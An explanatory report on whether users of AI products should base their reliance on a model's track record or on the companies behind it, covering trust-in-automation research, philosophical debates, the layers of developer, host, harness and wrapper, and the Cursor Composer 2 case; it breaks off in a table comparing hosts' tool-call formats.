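# Should users calibrate their reliance on an AI model or on the institution behind it?

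## Trust, reliance and the layers between a developer and a user

People who use an AI system have to decide how much of its output to act on without checking it. An accounting firm that receives 2,000 invoices a month might use an AI assistant to read the total from each. An employee could compare every total with the invoice, or one in ten, or none. The firm knows very little beyond the names of the product and the company that sells it, and how the assistant did on the invoices its staff checked.

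The firm's experience with past invoices is evidence about the system itself, and trust based on it is system-level trust. Institutional trust is based instead on the company's reputation, its commercial incentives and some prospect of redress if things go wrong. The two would be fairly easy to combine if the company on the bill had trained the model (the neural network that produces the answers), ran it on its own computers and never altered it, but the company may not meet any of these conditions.

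### Trust and reliance

The usual vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the person is uncertain and exposed to loss. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review of research on self-driving systems, calls this the most widely adopted definition in its field. The agent in the definition may be a human or a machine, though philosophers dispute whether a machine is a proper object of trust.

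Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. To distinguish it from trust, Lee and See borrowed a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill can all make behaviour differ from attitude. A bookkeeper who doubts the assistant may still accept all its totals the night before a filing deadline, while a colleague who thinks highly of it may type the figures in by hand because uploading the file takes longer. The firm can measure reliance as the share of totals that enter the books without anyone having looked at them.

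Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call relying on automation too much "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse." Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty as one case of misuse. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

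Calibration lies between misuse and disuse. Lee and See define it as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities, but *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) describes the concept as "heterogeneously defined and measured". The accounting firm has to decide what to do, so the definition that suits it is the match between how much it relies on the assistant and how reliable the assistant is. If the assistant misreads one total in twenty and nobody checks, about a hundred wrong totals enter the books every month, which is misuse on almost any view. If it misreads one in 2,000 and a clerk still compares every figure, the clerk works for days each month to catch a single error, which is probably disuse unless that error would be very expensive.

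Trust can match a system's capability on average and still be too high or too low for a particular function or at a particular time. Lee and See add two further requirements, functional and temporal specificity. Functional specificity means that trust follows the capability of each function instead of the system as a whole. The firm might accept typed invoices without checking them, for example, but check every photographed, handwritten one. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability over time. A firm that set its checking rate in January and never reviewed it has very little temporal specificity.

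More trust is not a goal in itself. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that researchers should aim for trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand, but that some still aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide people's reasons for trusting automation into performance, process and purpose. The division goes back to work by Lee and Moray in 1992 and parallels ability, integrity and benevolence in research on trust between people.

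Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. For the firm, this is the assistant's track record, the checked results of its past outputs on a given kind of task. The size of that record is a poor guide to its value. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that drivers' experience with an automated car should be measured by the number of distinct situations they have met rather than by hours or kilometres, since a driver who has only seen the car hold its lane on wide motorway curves is still inexperienced. By the same reasoning, six months of typed invoices from the same forty suppliers amount to less experience than the firm might think.

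Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether the present use is one they intended. Lee and See point out that automation has no intentions of its own but "embodies the intentionality of the designers", so to learn about purpose the firm has to learn about people and companies. It needs to know, for example, whether the seller designed the assistant to read financial documents or is offering a general chat product with an upload button, and whether the seller loses customers when totals are wrong or earns the same fee per page either way. A long run of correct totals is only weak evidence about such things.

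Process is how the system works and whether that suits the task. The operator of an older industrial controller could perhaps learn the rule by which it opened a valve, but an accounting firm can see only part of how its assistant works. The assistant may mark where on the page it found the total, and an employee can compare the mark with the figure. The firm depends on what the companies choose to publish to learn how the developer trained the model, what instructions it runs under, and whether one model or several do the reading. Process therefore falls between the record and the institution, because the firm can test part of it and must take the companies' word for the rest.

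In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) applied the scheme to AI, naming its parts ability, process integrity and intention benevolence. They warn that evidence about process can mislead, because many users assume a system is capable if it explains itself, without studying the explanation. They also separate trust in the model from trust in the company or brand behind it, and address only the former. This separation is slightly awkward, since intention benevolence concerns what people created the technology for, and a user can hardly judge that without judging those people.

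People infer one ground for trust from another. Someone who sees a system perform well infers that its process is sound, and someone who knows what its designers intended infers that its process is suitable and that it will therefore perform well. In an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) that Lee and See discuss, operators who had read a description of an automatic system's purpose began with high trust based on that purpose, before they had any record of its performance. A new customer who has read an AI product's sales page but not yet used the product is in much the same position.

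According to the research that Lee and See review, trust tends to be stable when it has several grounds and volatile when it has only one. They add that trust based on an understanding of motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. However, stability can worsen calibration. A user whose good opinion of the seller survives a month of wrong totals has robust trust, but that trust is mistaken about the assistant.

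Lee and See also report that people's general trust in institutions has no reliable relationship with their trust in particular individuals, and that employees' trust in a supervisor and their trust in the organisation depend on different factors. These findings concern attitudes among people, so they don't show whether a reputable company tends to make a reliable assistant. They suggest that a manager who asks staff whether they "trust the AI" will get some answers about the model and others about the company behind it.

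### From the weights to the screen

So far this report has treated the assistant as a single thing with a single maker. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a more typical arrangement, a customer-service chatbot where one organisation provides the model, another hosts it, and an application developer adds safety filters and specialised knowledge. Each party generally sees and controls only the components it manages, and typically nobody sees them all. The invoice assistant may have the same structure, with the following layers.

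| Layer | Who controls it | What can change while the name on the screen stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; where the weights are public, also anyone who modifies a copy | A newer version takes the place of the old one |
| Hosting hardware and software | The host, which may also be the developer | Numerical precision, limits on the length of answers, filters, routing of requests, bugs |
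| Harness | Whoever turns the model into a product: developer, host or seller | Instructions, tools, the way documents reach the model |
| Wrapper | The company that sells the product | Which model and which host the product uses |

The developer is the organisation that trains the model. Training produces the weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds to a given input. Some developers keep the weights private, and others publish them for anyone to download and run.

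The host runs the weights on its computers and answers requests sent to an endpoint, which is a network address together with a model name. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) divides the organisations in this layer into those that make infrastructure available, those that set it up, and those that create its hardware and system software. The choice of host can affect how well a model performs. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports testing several models with public weights on 198 multiple-choice questions, varying only the company that served them. Every model's score differed between hosts. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how long the model should reason was not passed correctly from an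 intermediary to the host, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the gap reflects poor service rather than poor reading or reasoning, though a user who needs the answer may not care about the difference.

Hosts can also save memory by storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which is called quantization. The programmer Simon Willison observed in August 2025 that even a user who knows which precision a host uses may be unable to predict how the model will perform there.

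The harness is the layer of instructions, settings and software around the model that turns it into a product. For the invoice assistant, it might include a step that converts each file to an image, an instruction to return the amount due, and a rule about currencies. If someone changes "amount due" to "total before tax" in that instruction, most of the figures will change even though the model is the same.

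Harnesses change fast, at least in programming, where researchers have measured them. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five widely used coding harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and they show one updating itself without any action by the user. They also ran 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved showed no statistically significant improvement, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Users who noticed a decline after such updates regularly blamed the model. Switching harnesses can matter more than updating one. On a standard programming test, Epoch AI reports differences between harnesses of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models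 from 2025. Reading the total on an invoice is much simpler than repairing software, so the effect there may well be smaller.

The instructions inside a harness often come from several parties. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, describe a "prompt stack" in which the model's provider sets rules that nobody downstream can override, the application's developer adds instructions within those limits, and the user's own preferences come last. Most providers keep their instructions confidential and can rewrite them at short notice. So the firm's request to read a total reaches the model together with text the firm has never seen.

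A wrapper is a product that one company builds on a model that another company trained or serves. If the firm buys its assistant directly from a developer that also hosts the model, it may have no wrapper to consider. If it buys a wrapper, the seller chooses the model and may later switch to another. Public weights do not let the customer inspect the whole product. Neumann and Singh note that even when anyone can inspect the model, the software and services around it may stay closed, and that once components interact, it can be hard to tell which of them caused a result.

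Technical names for models are more exact than product names, but developers guarantee different things about them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats each of its model names as a pinned version, a fixed copy of the model's weights that it commits not to replace under the same name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each word of the output can still change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the name "chat-latest" instead points to whichever model is newest in ChatGPT, and the company switched it to a different model in August, October and November 2026. The same log records that in September OpenAI fixed a fault that had made two models worse at reading images, without changing either model's name. In November OpenAI also began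 selling models paired with a harness for clinical questions, each pair under a single model name, so even a technical name may cover more than one layer.

An accounting firm that knows an AI product only by its name may not know what it is relying on. A silent update changes what a system does without anyone telling its users, so the product's past record may not apply to the current system. The totals that staff checked in March came from a system that may no longer be running in June. A rebranded model is sold under a new name that does not show who trained it, so the firm cannot look up the developer's reputation or published tests. A wrapper is a product that one company sells but that runs on other organisations' models and computers. The seller can disclose which model and host it uses, but if the firm has only the seller's name, it can learn about the reputation of the people who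 designed the upload page and wrote the contract, while the model that reads the invoices may come from another organisation.

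## Which questions the model's record answers and which the institution answers

Even if the accounting firm knows which companies are behind its invoice assistant, it still has to decide whether to study those companies or the assistant's past totals. Some philosophers say the firm can trust only the companies, because a machine has no motives and makes no commitments. Others think the totals are the evidence that matters, and some want both. The disagreement is partly about the word "trust", but it has practical consequences, because a user who checks only the past outputs or only the company will miss failures that checking the other would reveal.

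### Machines have no motives

In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group behind the European Commission's ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", called the guidelines' central idea "conceptual nonsense", since "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson titled an essay *No One Should Trust AI*. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, disagree with Metzinger but set out the reasoning behind his view. In their account of it, something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations to whoever trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so calling them either trustworthy or untrustworthy would be a category error.

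*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) supports the first premise by comparing three accounts of trust. In all three, a person who trusts someone is confident that they will do something, believes them competent to do it, and is vulnerable if they don't. The rational account requires nothing more, so it treats trust as a kind of prediction. The affective account adds that the trusted person acts out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they act out of a commitment to the relationship. AI satisfies only the rational account, which Ryan argues describes reliance rather than trust because it ignores why the other party acts. For example, an invoice assistant that misreads a total has malfunctioned, but it hasn't betrayed anyone the way a friend who repeats a secret has.

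Ryan also worries that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. If a manager tells a client "we trusted the assistant and it let us down", the manager leaves out the seller who advertised its accuracy and whoever decided that nobody needed to check. Ryan concludes only that people should speak of reliable AI instead of trustworthy AI, not that they should distrust it.

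The argument may also apply to trusting a company, since a company isn't a person either. The philosopher Katherine Hawley, whose work on trust informs much of this literature, doubted that anyone can separate trusting a group from merely relying on it. If she was right, moving trust from the assistant to its developer achieves less than it seems. But a company, unlike the assistant, can at least sign a contract and pay damages.

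### Replies to the charge of a category error

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. The phrase is unobjectionable in that sense, but a firm deciding whether to trust an AI model must then decide whether to trust the companies behind it.

*Trustworthy AI* (2024) appeals to ordinary speech. People say they trust their own car because it is a good brand, well maintained and almost new, but distrust a neighbour's old car that hasn't passed a safety test in years. Anyone who thinks trust in machines is impossible has to explain why so many people are mistaken. Some evidence suggests that people talk about AI in the same way. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, reports a study whose participants found it natural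 to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". However, how people talk is weak evidence about what they should do, and Ryan can reply that such trust exists but is misplaced. People's reasons for trusting the car are perhaps more interesting, because they mix facts about the maker with facts about the car.

Another reply is that a machine could have obligations. According to *Beyond the algorithm* (2026), the philosophers Simion and Kelp derive an AI system's obligations from its functions, some of which come from the designer's intentions and some from a history of successful performance. On their account, a system with a strong disposition to fulfil both kinds of obligation is as trustworthy as it could be, even without goodwill. An invoice reader gets its function from its designer, while a general chatbot might acquire the same function after accountants had used it successfully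 for years. A user applying the theory would have to know something about both the designer and the record. It is less clear that having a function creates an obligation, since a kettle has a function and few people think it has obligations.

Zanotti and colleagues propose separate notions of trust for people and for AI, with a common core. Both require reliability and something more, and both matter when someone is at risk. For AI, the additional requirements include fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their example is software that detects skin cancer, which has often matched or outperformed doctors in tests, although some programs did significantly worse on dark skin. Some of these requirements are therefore a matter of performance, since anyone who sorted the results by skin tone could see the gap. They are also concerned with who should answer for a wrong diagnosis,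 which no set of results can settle.

Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) offers the reply that is easiest to put into practice. Ferrario treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, whereas many philosophers define it as reliance plus some extra factor. On Ferrario's account, a user relies with more trust if they spend less effort on monitoring or are more confident that the system will perform.

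Ferrario illustrates this with Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all accept the system's correct answers and overrule its wrong ones. But Bob keeps going back to the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has had a data engineer build him a special interface. He relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but trusts it much less. Even if hospital rules fix the amount of checking, Bob's trust can grow as he becomes more confident in the system. Ferrario adds that reliance should also be calibrated, meaning that the system's actual capabilities should cause it.

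On this account, every case of reliance involves some degree of trust, and people can trust a machine without attributing motives to it. Ferrario accepts that some scholars will keep defending a richer notion of trust, and they could fairly object that the account describes something other than trust. What Ferrario calls trust is close to what the accounting firm already measures as reliance.

Ryan and Ferrario disagree about whether relying on a machine should be called trust, but the answer has little effect on the firm's decision. Both think people can rely on machines, and neither thinks a machine needs goodwill for that.

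### People who cannot assess the system

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, also put the institution first, but their argument doesn't depend on whether machines have motives. They focus on the general public, who often don't know that an AI system played a part in a decision about them. These people didn't choose the system and usually lack the expertise to assess it. Even someone who could assess one system could not keep up with all of them.

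Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs to see that someone with the right skills can examine AI systems and has the power to act on the findings, but does not need to trust individual systems. They therefore want companies to document their systems for outside auditors, and they want regulators to penalise failures visibly. They use "institution" to mean this arrangement of rules and enforcement, and expressly exclude the companies that make or use AI. They also think that explaining to the public how a system works would erode trust, because it implies that individuals have to judge the system for themselves.

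This argument works well for the accounting firm's clients, who may never learn that software read their invoices. It works less well for the firm, which chose the assistant, knows when it is using it, and has the invoices. Most of the regulation Knowles and Richards wanted did not exist when they wrote, so they were mainly arguing for creating it. The documentation Knowles and Richards describe for auditors to check includes performance and safety tests, so a member of the public who relies on the auditors also relies indirectly on that record.

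### What the record can show

The firm can start with the model's record instead, because it wants to know how well one assistant reads totals on its own suppliers' invoices. A company's reputation covers everything it sells, and even models from the same developer differ. The firm can check the assistant's totals directly, since the correct figure is usually printed on the invoice. It doesn't need to know the developer's motives to do this, because an incorrect total is an error whatever the developer intended.

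Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) make the idea of reliability at a task more precise. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that trust in AI is always trust that a system will keep some "contract", meaning a particular behaviour in a particular context. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. As with Lee and See's functional specificity, the invoice assistant might keep its contract for typed invoices and break it for handwritten ones.

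Jacovi and colleagues took this idea from Hawley and the philosopher Jonathan Tallant. Hawley thought that trusting people means relying on them to meet their commitments, including unspoken ones. The University of St Andrews's account of her work gives the example of a best friend who never promised to help in hard times but whose absence would still be a betrayal. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation. So although their account defines trustworthiness by what the model can do, it also implies that the developer ought to make the model do it.

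Jacovi and colleagues show why overall accuracy is a poor guide by comparing two models that are both right half the time. One guesses at random. The other is more accurate on some kinds of case than on others, and the user knows which kinds, so the user can rely on it for those. Suppose the firm's assistant gets 1,900 of 2,000 totals right. If the 100 errors are scattered at random, the firm has to check every total to find them. If they all fall among 200 photographed invoices, the firm can check those 200 and accept the rest.

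Past behaviour counts as evidence only if the evaluation resembles the cases in which the user will rely on the model. Jacovi and colleagues list several conditions. The answers used for checking must be correct, the sample must represent the real cases, those cases must not change much over time, and the measure of success must capture the contract. The firm could easily fail the last condition by counting only whether the digits are right, which would leave it with no record of whether the assistant gets the currency right. These conditions also presuppose that the model stays the same, which a customer of an online service can't assume.

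### Whether the system's quality causes the trust

Trust can match a system's quality by luck. Jacovi and colleagues call trust "warranted" only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they imagine someone making the model better or worse at keeping its contract. If the user's trust wouldn't change as well, it is unwarranted, even if the model is good.

They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together because well-funded projects tend to produce both. But the interface doesn't make the predictions accurate, and if the predictions got worse while the interface stayed the same, the user would still trust them.

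A company's reputation can work in much the same way. If the firm accepts every total because the developer is famous, and the host quietly switches to a weaker model, the firm will keep accepting every total, because its trust never depended on how well the assistant reads invoices. A firm that checked a hundred totals a month would probably notice a large decline and start checking more. Reputation does eventually respond to quality if enough customers find errors and complain publicly. Jacovi and colleagues require only that a change in the model could in theory alter the user's trust, so institutional trust can meet their definition. But it responds slowly, and a firm might post many wrong totals in the meantime.

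They also propose an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model worse or replace it with a perfect one, and measure trust again. A manager could run a small version by slipping some wrong totals into a practice batch and seeing whether staff start checking more.

### The assistant and its developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that users have to consider both the assistant and its developer. They worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so they were writing about companies like their own. They say users have expectations about competence, the ability to do what one is supposed to do, and alignment, the fit with the user's values and interests.

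According to Manzini and colleagues, an assistant is trustworthy if it is competent and aligned. They add that its developer must be able to build such an assistant and have the "competence, motives and commitments" to align it with users.

They illustrate alignment with an assistant that books holidays. The user thinks of it as a friend who chooses according to the user's tastes, but its designers made it more likely to book flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access. This assistant may be very competent. If the flights leave and the hotels have the rooms, its record of successful bookings would look excellent.

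Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that "assistant and developer" simplifies a long supply chain. In the invoice case, the company that sells the wrapper could introduce this sort of bias without the developer knowing, so the user has to ask about the motives of whoever controls each layer.

#### Does a trustworthy assistant need a well-motivated developer?

Taken literally, the claim about developers seems too strong. Suppose the accounting firm downloads a model with public weights, runs a fixed copy on its own computer, and finds that it reads thousands of the firm's invoices correctly. The developer may have cared only about getting rich, and may have since shut down. By the definition Jacovi and colleagues use, the model is still trustworthy for reading those invoices. The developer needed some competence to produce the model, but may never have thought about invoices.

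Manzini and colleagues have in mind general assistants that plan and act for the user in many parts of life. Nobody can test such an assistant in every situation it will meet, so more depends on what its developer was trying to achieve. This makes the claim much more plausible for a personal agent with access to a bank account than for a program that reads totals. Counting the wish to keep customers as a suitable motive would be a weaker defence, because the claim would then be true of most developers and wouldn't help a user choose between them.

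It is also more plausible as advice about what to investigate, where it matters a lot how easy it is to check outputs. Many invoices list the net amount, the tax and the total. A spreadsheet can test whether the first two add up to the third, and a clerk can look at the invoices where they don't. This won't catch every error, because the assistant might have read the figures from the wrong page. But if a user can check every output easily and completely, they don't need to trust either the assistant or the developer to get correct outputs. A bad assistant from an unscrupulous company would only waste their time. Manzini and colleagues accept that people generally need less trust as they gain more evidence.

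Even then, the user might want to know about the company, because checking the totals doesn't show what happens to the uploaded invoices, which contain the suppliers' names and prices.

Users who can't check a model's answers have no record of their own to consult, so the developer's competence and motives matter a great deal. For example, someone who asks an assistant which pension to choose may wait thirty years to learn how the choice turned out, and will probably never know how they would have done with better advice.

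This person may be just as unable to assess the developer. Manzini and colleagues point out that developers know far more than users about what an assistant optimises for and which safety checks it has undergone. They also cite the concern that companies can improve their reputations immediately by signing up to ethical principles and often suffer little for breaking them. So a user who can't check outputs has a reason to want evidence about the institution, but the available evidence may still be weak, and sometimes the sensible response is not to rely on the assistant.

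Users can also rely on an expert who has examined the assistant, which Jacovi and colleagues call evaluation "by proxy". A pensions adviser, for example, could try the assistant on a range of cases and judge its reasoning. The user then has to decide whether to trust the adviser, which is an ordinary question of trust between people.

Many uses fall between these extremes, because people can check a sample of the system's answers or find out later whether they were right. Bob cannot know the right diagnosis when he consults the system, but further examinations may reveal it, and the results can go into a record that he uses next time.

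### Confidence in outside rules

A user who can't check the outputs or judge the company's motives may still have good grounds for relying on it. Graham (2021), in *Data for sale*, argues that people in Britain should share health data with commercial companies on the basis of confidence rather than trust. The distinction comes from sociologists such as Niklas Luhmann and Anthony Giddens.

Graham defines relying on something as acting as though it will happen, and trusting someone as relying on them because of a belief about their motives or commitments. Confidence, which Graham calls "assured reliance", is relying on someone because outside rules and mechanisms give some assurance about what they will do.

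Someone who hires a lawyer may know nothing about the lawyer's character. The law degree and the licence to practise give some assurance of competence, and the client can seek formal sanctions if the lawyer fails to meet their obligations, so the client can have confidence even if the lawyer cares only about money or reputation. Similarly, drivers go through a green light because they have confidence in the traffic rules, without judging the drivers waiting at the red one.

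Graham gives reasons not to base dealings with companies on trust. A company's duty to its shareholders may override its commitments to others, and outsiders find it hard to monitor a large company well enough to learn its motives. Trust is also less valuable with companies than with friends. People value trust between friends for its own sake, but they want a company to handle their data properly and may not much care why it does.

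Mere reliance isn't enough either, because a company might reliably misuse data, and one that has behaved well so far may not continue to. Graham therefore wants enforceable rules, and points to the European Union's data protection regulation, which sets conditions on the use of personal data and allows large fines for breaking them.

Graham's notion of confidence weakens the claim that a trustworthy assistant needs a well-motivated developer, because rules can give a badly motivated company reasons to behave well. Manzini and colleagues partly accept this. They say evidence and documentation can in some cases "largely replace the need for direct trust in developers", and they want outside bodies to ensure the integrity of companies' own monitoring. What Knowles and Richards call public trust in an institution is very close to Graham's confidence.

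Confidence can also be mistaken. Graham describes a person who relies on a direct-to-consumer genetic test because they wrongly assume that only reliable tests can be sold. A customer who assumes that somebody must have approved an AI product before its release could be making the same mistake. Rules also work better against some failures than others. A law can punish a seller for passing on the firm's invoices. If the model misreads a smudged figure, a contract may determine who pays for the error, but no law can make the model read the figure correctly.

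### Matching the evidence to the failure

Whether the record or the institution is better evidence depends on which failure the user is worried about. The record is useful for failures that show up in outputs the user can check and that happen often enough for the user to have seen them. The table applies this to the invoice assistant, and its evidence about the institution includes the rules that bind a company.

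| Failure | Example | Better evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine error | The assistant misreads one photographed total in twenty | Record | The errors are common and the right figure is on the page, so the firm can estimate the error rate on its own invoices. The company's motives add very little. |
| Rare severe error | It reads 1,200 as 120,000 once in many thousands of invoices | Institution, though the evidence may be weak | The firm has probably never seen a case. A seller with many customers can collect such cases, and the firm can ask whether it does so and who bears the loss. The firm can also limit the damage by checking every large sum. |
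| Advice slanted towards a paying third party | It recommends a payment service that pays the seller a commission | Institution | Each recommendation may look reasonable, and there may be no single right answer to compare it with. The firm learns more from finding out how the seller earns its money. Comparing many recommendations with independent advice might still reveal a strong slant. |
| Misuse of data | The seller passes suppliers' prices to another company | Institution | The totals are correct whether or not this happens. The firm has to look at the contract, the company's conduct, outside audits and the penalties for misuse. |
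| Altered behaviour after an update | It begins to return totals before tax | Record, if the firm makes a new one after the update | The old results came from a different system. A company that announces its updates helps the firm to know when to test again, but it may not know how they affect this firm's invoices. |

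## Finding out whose model is answering and who serves it

Before weighing either kind of evidence, the accounting firm has to find out who trained the model behind its invoice assistant, who runs that model, and who wrote the software around it. Then it can check what the seller has promised in writing about each.

### Asking the model

The quickest check is to ask the assistant "Which model are you?", but the answer is weak evidence. The model generates it like any other text, from its training and the instructions that arrive with the request. If those instructions call it LedgerBot, it will probably give that name, whoever trained it. If they don't name it, it answers from its training, which may have included a lot of text about other companies' models, or text those models wrote. A company that trains the model further can also teach it a new name.

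If an assistant misidentifies its model, that therefore doesn't prove fraud. An answer that matches the seller's claim is also weak evidence, because a seller who has swapped an expensive model for a cheap one can instruct the cheap one to give the expensive one's name. An answer that goes against the seller's interest is perhaps slightly stronger evidence. If a company advertises its own model and the assistant names a different developer, the firm using the assistant has good reason to ask the company about it, though the cause could still be stray text in the training data.

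### Who trained the model

The firm can read the seller's documentation and then ask for the developer's name and the exact version of the model. If the seller says the model is its own, the firm should also ask whether the seller trained it from scratch, because a company can start from weights someone else published. The coding company Cursor did this in March 2026 with a model it called Composer 2.

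VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Cursor, which sells a program for writing software with AI, announced its Composer 2 model without saying that it was built from Kimi K2.5, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer who posts as Fynn discovered this within hours by using a program that displays outgoing requests and finding the model's ID in one of Cursor's. This works only if the customer's computer sends a request that names the model. If the invoice assistant is a website, the seller's server contacts the host, and the accounting firm can see only its own traffic to the seller.

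Both companies then confirmed the connection. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud "to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's Rush names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and thanks the team behind it.

It is less clear whether Cursor owed its users this information from the start. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, on cozypet's personal web page, quotes a clause in the Kimi K2.5 licence about prominently displaying the model's name in a product's interface, and notes that Cursor's interface showed only "Composer 2". But Moonshot described Cursor's use as part of an authorised commercial partnership, whose terms may differ from the public licence. Either way, customers can't rely on a licence to ensure that a product displays its base model's name.

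#### What the new name did to the evidence

A customer who looked up Composer 2 on launch day would have found mainly Cursor's own results. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) lists a score of 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. Cursor made that benchmark from its own engineers' work. Other people had tested and used Kimi K2.5, but a customer who knew only the name Composer 2 had no reason to look for their findings.

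The name also directed customers to only one of the two companies whose reputations mattered. VentureBeat writes that Cursor presented Composer 2 as evidence that it was a serious AI research lab. Cursor's reputation was relevant because Cursor chose the base model, trained it further and sold the result. But Moonshot chose the original training data and decided which tests to run before releasing the weights, and a customer who investigated only Cursor would have learned nothing about those decisions.

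Moonshot also said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a platform hosted by a third company, Fireworks. People who are uneasy about a foreign developer often worry about where their data goes, which depends more on the host than on who trained the model. Customers had to ask about Cursor and Fireworks if they were worried about the privacy of their code, and about Moonshot as well if they were worried about biases or hidden flaws from the original training.

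An accounting firm might also buy a second assistant to check the first one's totals, and treat agreement between them as a sign that a total is right. If both sellers started from the same public weights and sold the result under their own names, the two assistants may misread the same smudged figures in the same way. The firm would then trust their agreement too much, because the two checks are not fully independent.

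#### Whether further training makes it a different model

Cursor can reply that Composer 2 is more than a relabeled Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of further training. Cursor first continued the model's pretraining on data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many coding tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. (The Decoder gives this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim.) For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the computing power at 85%.

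Customers care about how a model behaves, and computing power only measures the effort put into it. Comparing Cursor's two versions is more useful because both start from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. On Cursor's *Composer* page, the newer version scores 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and the older one scores 61.7%. On a harder edition of CursorBench, the scores are 63.2% and 52.2%. These are Cursor's own figures, but if they are roughly right, knowing the base model would not have been enough to predict how well either version codes.

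The base model still matters. Rush reports that improving the model's knowledge before reinforcement learning reliably produced a better agent, so a poorer starting model would presumably have led to a poorer Composer. Further training also changes some abilities much more than others. Cursor trained its model to write software, and there is no particular reason to think this made it better at reading a photographed invoice. The base model's published results may be the best evidence available for a task like that, although further training could also have made the model worse at it. So the reply seems right about coding and doubtful about everything else, and the customer is better off knowing the name of the base in both cases.

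Cursor now says on its product page that Composer 2.5 uses Moonshot's model. It also says that it releases improved versions of Composer several times a day, based on how people use it. Because the weights of such a model keep changing, a customer can know every model it was built from and still not know which version is answering.

Sometimes more than one company trains a model. Moon (2026) reported in July, in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, that SpaceX's AI business had trained a new model jointly with Cursor, which was still a separate company. A buyer of such a model would have two developers to look into.

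### Who runs the model

A model with public weights can have many more hosts than one with private weights, which is usually served only by its developer and perhaps a few large cloud companies. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, looked at 29 hosts in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. They argue that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is buying, because hosts differ in speed, how much text they accept at once, and how they report errors. An assistant that works with one host may fail on long documents with another. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the hosts' answers were equally good. They work for AI Ping, a service that routes requests between hosts.

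Sellers have a financial reason to change hosts. In one comparison, running the model Qwen3-32B by routing requests among hosts cost 37.8% less than buying access from its developer. A company that sells a wrapper at a fixed monthly price keeps any such saving. So the firm should ask whether the seller uses one host or several, and whether that can change from one invoice to the next.

#### Honest hosts with different results

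Moonshot has published some of the most detailed comparisons of hosts that run the same weights. After complaints about its Kimi K2 models, it sent the same 4,000 requests to its own service and to many others, and examined the tool calls in the responses. A tool call is a message the model produces to make other software do something, such as look up a supplier in a database. It has to follow an exact format, or the software can't read it. The table shows the share of tool calls with a valid format for some of the services in Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, from tests on 15 November 2025.

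| Host | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2-0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
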